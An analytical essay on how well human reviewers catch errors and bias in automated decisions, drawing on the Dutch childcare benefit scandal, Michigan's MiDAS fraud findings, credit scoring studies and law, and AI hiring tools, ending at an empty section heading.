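Reviewers should find errors more easily in benefits than in lending, because entitlement usually depends on facts that a document can prove. Official figures from the Netherlands and Michigan suggest that agencies can easily waste this advantage. Dutch officials made the final decision on every claim that a risk model flagged, and families still lost whole benefits over small mistakes. In Michigan, software made most fraud findings against unemployed people on its own, and the state later reversed 85% of those findings, along with 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator.

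### What did the Dutch officials see?

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households receive it. The benefits agency pays it in advance, before checking the claim, and reclaims any overpayment later, so a mistake on the form can turn into a large debt. To catch mistakes earlier, the agency began using a risk model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits.

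The country's data protection authority describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). Every month, software compared new and amended claims with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. The agency sent the claims with the highest scores to its staff and, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), automatically approved those with low scores.

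Accounts of the threshold differ. The data protection authority, citing a staff statement, reports that reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring claims each month. The agency said they received, in principle, every claim above 0.8 and some lower ones. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, said the number depended on how many staff were available. The model sent about 26,000 childcare claims to reviewers over 80 months, or 325 a month, which fits the minister's account better than a fixed 100. If the minister's account is right, the threshold moved with review capacity, which kept the queue manageable but made a family's chance of a check depend partly on how many staff were available.

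The reviewer could not see which indicators had raised a claim's score, so he had no way to notice if, for example, the software had calculated the distance to the nursery from an old address. In effect he was checking the claimant, not the score, by asking her for evidence that she met the legal conditions, such as her working hours, her payments towards the childcare and a registered provider. He could ask for a few documents or for complete records covering a longer period. The agency paid nothing on a new claim until he had finished.

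### How small gaps became large debts

The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), puts the total at almost 93,000 claims, about 67,000 of them for rent benefit. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they were not simply confirming the software's flags. On these figures, the model appears good at finding incorrect claims and the reviewers appear conscientious.

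But the agency defined an incorrect claim very broadly. Until October 2019 it applied the rules in a way that the state secretary called too strict in hindsight. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the costs, the reviewer could treat the whole claim as unjustified. For example, if a mother had received €9,000 in benefit and was €200 short on her own payments, the agency could reclaim all €9,000.

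Parents who could not repay their debt at once could ask for a personal repayment plan, but the agency refused one to anyone it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Staff often applied this label without enough evidence, or too quickly once the debt passed a certain amount. As a result, some families could end up below subsistence level.

Human review gives little protection against a harsh rule if the reviewers apply the same rule. A reviewer who reclaimed the €9,000 had made no error by the agency's standard, just as a loan officer makes no error by the bank's standard when he refuses someone who does score below the threshold. An audit that counted only departures from the rules would have found nothing to correct.

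### Did the score make reviewers harsher?

A reviewer who knows software has ranked a claim among the riskiest may read it with more suspicion. In its study, the agency checked for this by comparing 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways. Employees who had never handled cases from the model recorded each step the original reviewer took, and two outside professors oversaw the work.

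The study found no sign that reviewers treated the model's cases more harshly. They phoned the claimant or a third party, such as the nursery, in 140 of the 1,200 cases from the model and in 83 of the others. The largest difference, however, was that reviewers more often marked the model's cases for special handling afterwards, though this seldom led to another check.

This result is only weakly reassuring, because the comparison cases also carried a high-risk label. In the childcare comparison, a procedure called "high benefit, high risk" had picked out claims above a certain amount. In the rent comparison, an earlier reviewer had marked people for further checks, but this group proved unsuitable because reviewers often did nothing with the files. The study therefore shows at most that a high score made reviewers no harsher than another warning did. They might have treated the same claims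 more leniently without any warning.

The study also did not assess whether any decision was right. According to the study, the rules and the available information may have changed since, so a new judgement could differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's care. That is a fair reason, but the error rate of these reviews remains unknown.

### Errors in the selection itself

The model gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The agency removed this indicator in October 2018, after it stopped helping to predict incorrect claims. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged the indicator's use discriminatory. In 2017, the tax authority, which then ran the benefits agency, had told the regulator that nationality was not a selection criterion. The agency's director conceded in 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete.

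The Dutch government replied to Amnesty International that nobody had shown that officials stopped benefits because of nationality. The agency's study is consistent with this, since the sampled files contained no information about nationality. Amnesty answers that the discrimination happened earlier, when the model selected people for investigation.

Amnesty is right that fair reviewers cannot undo an unfair selection. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 families and 100 claims with a small gap in the paperwork, spread evenly among the claims. If the model sends half of the first group's claims to reviewers and a tenth of the second group's, about 50 families in the first group and ten in the second lose their benefit, even if the reviewers treat every file identically. No reviewer could discover the problem from their own files, because reviewers never see the claims that the model doesn't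 select.

The agency also used reviewers' decisions to train the model. According to the state secretary, it manually reviewed every claim from people on a list, and the model learned from those reviews what an incorrect claim looked like. If a reviewer rejected a claim over a small missing payment, the model could learn to look for more claims like it. If the agency then cited the high rejection rate as proof that the model was accurate, that rate would partly reflect the agency's own strictness.

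Officials also selected people themselves, so removing the software would not have solved everything. Amnesty reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the agency investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A separate team investigated suspected organised fraud, often at particular childcare providers, and its work could lead to manual checks on all the parents who used them. The state secretary says these investigations did not use the risk model.

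It is therefore hard to say how much of the wider scandal the model caused. The government resigned in January 2021, and by that June 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected for either benefit, about 5,500 are officially recognised as victims, but the selection may not have caused the harm in every case.

Even an accurate prediction can mislead if an official uses it for a decision other than the one it was designed for, a misuse that Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) warn about in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. The Dutch model predicted which claims were incorrect, but a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the agency had confused this with the risk of fraud. Michigan's software similarly inferred dishonesty from incorrect figures, usually without human review.

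### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. Northern Express (2025), a Michigan newspaper, describes the fraud accusation against a woman named Martin, who worked part-time while claiming benefits. She had to report her pay every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud.

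If Martin had earned $300 in the first week and $100 in the second, she would have reported $200 for each, understating her pay by $100 and then overstating it by $100. Anyone who looked at both weeks together would have seen that the total was right and that an honest mistake was by far the most likely explanation, but no employee looked. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

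The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The numbers of cases reversed and upheld below are calculated from the percentages it reports.

| | Decided by computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
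| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |
| Findings upheld | about 6,000 | about 12,700 |

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. A fraud finding requires both an overpayment and intent to deceive, and wage records provide little evidence of intent. In other cases, the agency relied on an employer's wage figures for a whole quarter, then discovered that the claimant had not earned those wages in the weeks she was unemployed.

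The 85% therefore measures wrong accusations of fraud, and many of the wrongly accused may still have owed some money. But an accusation is serious in itself because it brings penalties. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million after the reversals.

### How much did the investigators correct?

The error rate was roughly half as high when a person was involved, but human review may not have caused the difference. The agency's release doesn't explain how it chose cases for referral. If it referred those with the strongest evidence, fewer of them would have been wrong from the start, and the investigators might have corrected nothing.

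The figures could also understate what the investigators did. All 22,589 cases ended in a fraud penalty, so the count omits anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose that 85 in every 100 referred cases were originally wrong, the same rate as in the other cases, and that investigators never cleared a guilty claimant. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, investigators must have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people and penalised the other 12, along with the 15 who had committed fraud. The agency would then have referred about 84,000 cases to investigators in under two years and dropped about 62,000 of them, which seems unlikely for an office with a backlog.

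The truth is probably somewhere in between, but these totals don't show where. To establish that, the agency would need to publish how many people the investigators cleared, or to have referred cases at random.

"Human involvement" is also a loose term here. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counted roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", which could mean a full investigation or very little. By August the agency instead counted 22,589 cases that had gone to an investigator, and it did not explain the change.

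The staff were probably short of time as well. Government Technology, a magazine about public-sector computing, cites a September 2014 report by the firm CSG, which found that old cases made up 33% of the agency's workload. These were more complicated than new ones, partly because the agency had converted the data from an earlier system. Meanwhile, MiDAS was producing fraud findings on claims going back to 2007.

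Whatever difference the investigators made, a 44% error rate is very high for decisions that accuse someone of fraud. If the later review was right, a person the agency penalised after a referral was nearly as likely to be innocent as guilty.

The later review is the best evidence from Michigan that employees can find such errors. By asking separately whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether she had attempted fraud, reviewers reversed about 44,100 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%. The agency was under political pressure to correct its errors, and its staff may have favoured reversal, just as the original process favoured findings of fraud. But independent judges also reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in appeals outside this review in the year to September 2016, sometimes because of facts the agency had not seen.

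### Why so few errors came back as complaints

Those 62,784 findings had all stood because nobody appealed them. Another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total, went through the appeals process. If Michigan had reviewed only appealed cases, it would have left some 44,000 wrong findings in place.

The Dutch figures are similar. The 93,000 claims led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. Even if every objection came from someone whose benefit a reviewer had cut or stopped, only about 6% of those people objected.

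A low rate of complaints does not always mean that decisions are right, and it did not in Michigan. People may not know what to dispute. Martin did not learn what the software had compared, and Amnesty International reports that Dutch parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. The Dutch reviewer got no reasons from the model and so had none to give the parent.

### Agreeing takes a click, disagreeing takes a reason

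Complaints also affect how reviewers behave, because they are one of the few ways a reviewer learns that he was wrong to confirm a result. In many systems, as in the bank example, he can agree with one click but must justify an override in writing, which takes time and gives his manager something to criticise.

Suppose a benefits clerk reviews an automated decision to stop a payment and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is wrong. If wrongly stopping a payment is as bad as wrongly continuing one, he should override the decision. Suppose also that 7% of people appeal when he wrongly confirms a decision, while his manager reads every override and spots every mistaken one. If he confirms, the chance that anyone will confront him with a mistake is 70% of 7%, or about 5%. If he overrides, the chance is 30%, about six times as high, even though overriding is the better decision.

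On these assumptions, overriding the software is safer for the clerk only when he is more than 93% sure that it is wrong. When he is between 50% and 93% sure, overriding is better for the claimant but riskier for the clerk. Counting the time he spends writing the justification would raise the 93% threshold further.

This clerk distrusts the result but confirms it anyway, like the judges and physicians who follow risk tools to protect themselves, so training him to be more sceptical would do little good. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that the software is accurate, since it could also come from an office that discourages clerks from disagreeing with the software.

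In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article about American public agencies, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and managers' approval can make it rational for staff to rely on software, and that staff get worse at spotting errors when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. He also reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Kazim and Tomlinson cite work by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera which suggests that people may also rely more on automation when a task demands too little of them, as repeatedly clicking "confirm" presumably does.

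The Dutch files show a slightly different kind of unequal effort. The model did not recommend a decision, so reviewers had nothing to confirm. But when a claimant didn't answer a letter asking for evidence, the reviewer could send a reminder and wait, or go straight to cutting the benefit. In its study, the agency counted how often reviewers sent the reminder.

| Claims in the sample | Letter asking for evidence | No full reply | Reminder sent |
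| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childcare, selected by the model | 448 of 600 | 221 of 448 | 71 of 221 |
| Childcare, selected for a high amount | 499 of 600 | 197 of 499 | 14 of 197 |
| Rent, selected by the model | 423 of 600 | 186 of 423 | 44 of 186 |

Among childcare claimants who had not fully replied, reviewers sent a reminder to 32% of those selected by the model and only 7% of those in the comparison group. The study drew its sample by outcome, so these percentages do not describe all 93,000 claims, and it did not record why reviewers skipped the reminder. The pattern is still troubling. Skipping the reminder was quicker for the reviewer, but it meant that a parent who had missed one letter could lose the benefit without anyone establishing that she was ineligible.

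An agency can arrange the work so that the reviewer's easiest option favours the claimant. If the software had sent a reminder automatically and the reviewer had needed to write a reason before stopping a benefit, haste would have led to fewer wrong refusals. This arrangement would also have let through more incorrect claims, which is presumably why an agency under pressure to fight fraud did not use it. Amnesty says the Dutch authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud operation, which gave them a reason to prefer the harsher result.

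### What have the agencies changed?

Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and the agency said in 2017 that only trained staff made them. The change ended the kind of decision that had the 85% reversal rate, but it did not by itself fix whatever had caused the 44% rate.

Complaints continued, and in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer said he received calls every day from people with problems similar to those of years earlier. One claimant said the state was taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards an alleged debt of almost $2,600. "I was found non-fraudulent, so they really shouldn't be taking anything," she said. Her account is one side of a dispute, and she may have owed money for another reason. But it points to a practical weakness, since clearing a claimant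 of fraud helps her only if the correction also reaches the system that collects debts.

Other states could still repeat Michigan's mistake. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, published as claims surged during the Covid-19 pandemic, reports that researchers feared states would cut human review of fraud charges. It says doing so would breach federal due process requirements. When claims surge, agencies have the most reason to save staff time, and wrong findings would affect the most people.

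The Dutch agency permanently shut down its risk model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law, but the government has not given up automated selection. In written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), it set out advice from the data protection authority. An agency may use software to decide whose claim needs a closer look, provided that it meets certain conditions and that any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful manual handling. The old model would have had difficulty meeting that last condition even with careful and generous reviewers, because selection alone was enough to hold up payment of a new claim.

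## What has human review done in credit decisions?

Loan officers are at a disadvantage compared with benefits staff, because no document can prove that an applicant would have repaid. In several field studies, officers improved on automated advice when they knew something the software did not, or could see that the reasons given for it did not fit the case. They did worse when they were tired, chasing targets or handling complicated loans. In some banks, a clearly negative recommendation rarely reaches anyone with the power to change it.

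### How a German bank decides

For *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin interviewed 19 experts, ten of them employed by lenders, about consumer loans of up to about €1 million. In the usual process they describe, the bank combines its own records, such as the applicant's income, spending and account history, with a score from a credit bureau, usually Schufa. Rules set by the bank's management then turn this information into a green, yellow or red rating. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, red means they should refuse it, and yellow means the system has no clear recommendation and the application goes to a risk analyst.

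Analysts have much more discretion than front-desk staff, according to the institute's longer German report, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues' *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025). Front-desk staff have practically no discretion when the light is green or red. They could look up the score, but the screen does not show it by default and they rarely do. Analysts receive the automated rating along with everything else the bank knows, and can depart from the rating in either direction. They usually decide only one or two cases a day.

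At two cases a day each, ten analysts would review about 400 files in a month, or 4% of the 10,000 refusals in the earlier caseload example. The bank can review cases this thoroughly only because the traffic light system settles most applications without an analyst. A red case gets a second look only if a front-desk employee notices something unusual or the customer asks for one.

Smaller loans may have no human reviewer. BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), an article by Germany's financial regulator, reports that some banks handle instalment loans fully automatically. If the client is new, an employee may still record the rating, confirm the terms and enter them in the contract, but this is closer to clerical work than to review. BaFin found no fully automated loans for buying or building homes, where employees have to verify the data and the property's value.

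The institute's interviewees described software that applies fixed rules, while BaFin says lenders typically use statistical methods such as logistic regression. Both may be right about different banks, and Züger and colleagues acknowledge that practices may vary beyond their small sample. More worryingly, some employees who use these systems every day seem unsure what kind of systems they are. Several spoke of "AI" when managers said the bank used simple rules. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the institute's English summary, warns that such confusion can lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

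### What can an analyst learn that the score misses?

An adviser at the German bank HypoVereinsbank gave the researchers two examples. In one, parents on parental leave wanted a home loan. The adviser had not expected the bank to agree, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. In the other, the rating system's rules treated a man close to retirement as having no income. He had accepted a severance offer from his employer, and the money would easily cover the ten months until his pension started.

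Both cases depend on income that the applicant does not have yet but can confidently expect. HIIG adds that an employee can consider alternative collateral, such as property, which the rules may overlook. Like a guarantor, such collateral can justify lending at a higher risk.

An applicant may be unable to mention such facts online. One banking expert complained that automated application forms have no free-text field, so customers whose situation does not fit the boxes cannot describe it. An employee at a branch can ask them about it. Züger and colleagues therefore see front-desk staff as more than clerks. Staff must follow the traffic light, but they can help customers avoid mistakes on the form and can start a manual process for unusual cases.

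Personal judgement can also count against an applicant. The same adviser described colleagues who refused a business customer because another customer in that sector had once defaulted, which is weak evidence about other businesses in the sector. Another expert had heard a lender's representative say the bank would refuse a consumer loan if the employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked fine.

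The examples of parental leave, severance pay and the unlucky sector all come from one adviser, and the researchers did not establish whether the customers repaid. These examples show the kind of fact that a score can leave out, but not how often finding such a fact leads to better lending.

### Do loan officers improve on the software?

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used software that gave each customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommendation, and asked them to use it to add their expertise and private information. After the change, these suppliers' departures from the software's limits grew by 18% more than those of the other suppliers.

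The suppliers with the slider did better on their customers' later payments and credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. This fits the argument that reviewers add value through information the score does not reflect, and suggests that their advantage shrinks as software gains access to more kinds of data.

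Where suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, but their later sales also grew more. They may have accepted more risk deliberately to win business, which was an error by the software's measure but which a supplier might reasonably consider worthwhile. The experiment was short, and Costello and colleagues caution that trade credit may not represent other lending. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the software to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

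A Chinese small-business lender has gone further in letting people overrule its software. It made fully automated decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to refuse too many applicants. The AI now produces a report using more than 20,000 variables, and an officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied about 18,500 loans the company approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

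| Average for approved loans | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 13,377 | 13,153 |

The officers' terms earned slightly more than the AI's in 52% of cases, but some very bad results pulled their average below the AI's. This doesn't mean that the overrides lost money, because the profit in the AI column is an estimate of what the company would have earned by lending on the AI's terms, even to the 61% whom the AI would have refused. If the company had followed the AI, it would have earned nothing from those borrowers, though it could have lent the money to others. The table is a better test of the officers' terms than of their decisions to override. It also leaves out everyone the officers refused.

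The study is more informative about when officers do well. They added more to profit when their written comments included information such as a borrower's standing with suppliers, support from family members or an explanation for a lawsuit. This information was especially valuable when they overrode a refusal. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might have been trying to meet a weekly target. They also did worse at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner, though the effect of fatigue was small, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the amount lent. These are correlations, so the officers may have received different cases at those times.

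In July 2024 the company began giving explicit weight to defaults when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, the information in their comments was more valuable, and most of the signs of poor incentives did less harm, but fatigue and complicated applications did more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new policy made the work more demanding. If so, rewarding careful decisions may help only when officers also have enough time to make them.

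In a randomised experiment in car lending, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that loans underwritten by an algorithm had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This is evidence against automating the easy cases and giving people the hard ones, as some banks do.

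The experiment compared people with software, not software alone with software that people review, so it does not settle whether review helps. As Chen and colleagues point out, the car underwriters also had an incentive to offer cheap loans to win customers. A German analyst who spends half a day on a file and can ask about a severance payment may do better. The result does suggest that cases that are hard for software should go to a person only when that person has evidence the software lacks.

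### When overrides improved lending

Loan officers can also catch errors by noticing that the software's reasons do not make sense. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied whether loan evaluators at a real lender could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu said in an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that seeing the factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but made their overrides more selective and more likely to be right.

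The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated factors seemed to contradict each other or the case. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusal even though the most important factors it listed all favoured the applicant. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. The successful overrides mainly prevented wrong refusals, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

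Explanations helped more here than in most of the laboratory experiments, probably because a contradiction gives the reviewer something specific to check. Looking for contradictions would not have exposed the missing credit limit, though, because software working from a wrong figure can still give consistent reasons.

A field experiment with an Asian microloan company supports the same conclusion. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

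### Can reviewers stop a discriminatory AI?

Reviewers who correct individual errors may still let discrimination through. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The centre first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

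The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" AI predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and received a payment that depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

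Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally, and only weakly. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the rival's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than the group without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because participants gave the advice less weight than its accuracy justified. The warning about discrimination might explain why some people ignored the generic AI, but not why they ignored the fair one just as much.

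The grades still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women, and their choices also shifted away from Italians.

Weak influence can have this effect because it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose reviewers choose between an equally qualified man and woman 1,000 times and pick the woman 520 times. If an AI changes only 50 of those decisions, all in favour of the man, they pick her 470 times. Reviewers would now pick the man more often, even though each could truthfully say he usually ignores the AI.

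Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. But those preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups, so the AI neither reduced nor increased the effect of participants' biases. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

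The task was very different from a bank's. The 705 banking participants predicted how much strangers would return in a game, for stakes of a few euros, and saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI could use. They could not consult a file or phone anyone, so they had little chance to add anything. Real reviewers might correct more errors, but they might also be easier to influence, because a bank is unlikely to label its own system discriminatory. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. That seems sensible, because no single pair of applicants would have revealed the pattern.

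### When is the bureau's score itself the decision?

A bank's reviewer offers little protection if a low score from the credit bureau almost always leads to a refusal. The EU Court of Justice considered this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), after a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor Schufa score. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Schufa, the credit bureau, argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan.

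The Court wanted to close a gap in which the bureau could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but the EU Court did not say what percentage of refusals would show that a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank that refused 980 of every 1,000 low scorers would find it hard to deny doing so, while a bank that refused 600 after analysts had read the files would have a better case. A bank's record of overrides may therefore matter as legal evidence as well as a measure of review.

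Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly, to mean that a decision remains automated if an employee merely accepts a system's recommendation. Extending the judgment to a bank's own traffic light in this way is plausible, but the case concerned a bureau's score and the lender that relied on it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her personal data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but saying how different data would have changed the outcome may be acceptable. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the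 competing interests.

An explanation of that kind could have exposed the error in the loan example. If the bank had told the applicant that card use of 36% rather than 90% would have raised her score from 612 to 650, she would have known at once which figure to challenge.

### What can a refused applicant demand?

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, she can ask for human intervention. She can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her about the right to a human assessment. The right applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee click to confirm.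 It does not cover mortgages or guarantee her a loan.

The right's effect will depend partly on how many people use it. If 6% of the 10,000 refused applicants in the earlier example asked for a review (about the share of Dutch benefit claimants who objected), the bank would have 600 files to check. At 30 minutes each, that would take 300 hours, a quarter of the time its ten reviewers have. The reviewers could manage this, but they will find little if they see only the same score and threshold again.

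American law gives a refused credit applicant a right to reasons but no general right to a human reviewer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the specific principal reasons for refusing her or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough. The same rules apply when the lender uses a complicated model.

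Even a specific reason, such as "high balances relative to limits", may not show the applicant that a credit limit is missing from the bureau's file, so she would need to see the file itself. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on the file must name the bureau, and she can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. She could get the blank field corrected without anyone at the bank reviewing her application, though she would probably have to apply again to get the loan.

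## What has human review done in hiring and dismissal?

Employers that recruit online often receive more applications than their managers can read, and many use software to score the applicants first. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at about 30 such employers for a report published in March 2026. Most said their tools only supported decisions, because a manager saw the scores and chose who went through. The ICO found that managers often did make that choice for applicants with high scores, but hardly ever for those with low scores.

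### Green files and red files

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, gives the example of a hiring tool that questions candidates and rates each one red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice he concentrates on the green candidates and gives them a real review. He reads some of the amber candidates' answers and glances at the red candidates' answers before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked to confirm them.

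Unlike many reviewers, this manager has the evidence and the authority to change the result, but he probably lacks the time. Suppose 200 people apply, the tool rates 30 green, 50 amber and 120 red, and a proper reading takes ten minutes. Reading the green files takes five hours, and reading all 200 takes 33. If he reads only the green files, he can correct the tool's errors in candidates' favour but not its errors against them. Suppose the tool has wrongly rated one candidate in ten in each group. He will probably discover the three weak candidates among the greens, at the latest when he interviews them, but he will reject the 12 good candidates among the reds without finding out that they were good.

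This is sensible for him, since he has one post to fill and 30 promising candidates, but it disadvantages the applicants whose applications he doesn't read. The ICO therefore says employers can either make sure that every candidate gets meaningful human involvement, or accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards the law requires. It also rejects the argument that choosing the tool's settings counts as human involvement, since that happens long before anyone applies.

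Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is. In a survey that the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely. A 2024 American survey found that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Both figures may be too low, because an employer whose manager only glances at the red files would presumably say that a human reviews them.

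### Does reading the file remove the bias?

Reading every file would help less if the recommendation influences how people choose between candidates. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested for this influence with 528 people and 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers matched the main candidates' work histories for quality and signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. All the candidates were men, and each participant compared white candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones.

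The participants made two selections as controls, one without AI and one with recommendations that favoured neither group. In two further scenarios, the simulated AI favoured one group either moderately or completely. Across 1,526 scenarios, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often in the controls, but chose the favoured group's candidates up to 90% of the time when the AI was biased. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the HR trade publication HCAMag, links the 90% figure to the severely biased AI. People also followed the moderate bias, which is more worrying because Wilson and colleagues based its size on how real language models ranked résumés.

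The direction of the AI's bias made little difference to whether people followed it. They followed an AI that favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs, in line with common stereotypes, and one that did the reverse. Selective adherence, where people follow advice mainly when it matches their own preferences, would have produced a clear gap between the two, so these participants seem to have been deferring to the AI.

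However, the candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. Someone with four minutes and no strong reason to prefer any candidate might reasonably use the recommendation to break the tie. Each choice would be defensible, and the discrimination would be visible only across all the choices together. The experiment therefore shows how bias gets past reviewers when applicants are closely matched, as the strongest applicants often are, but not whether people would accept an obviously weaker candidate.

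This may partly explain why deference was much lower in the European Commission's experiment, where professionals were paid to choose well between applicants who really differed. Wilson's participants were not professional recruiters, although in an exploratory analysis their hiring experience made no difference to their choices.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and social status. This helped a little and could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by 13%. Asking reviewers whether they trust the software would be a poor safeguard, since even people who thought the recommendations were bad or unimportant still followed the bias in some conditions.

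### Can software be too good to supervise?

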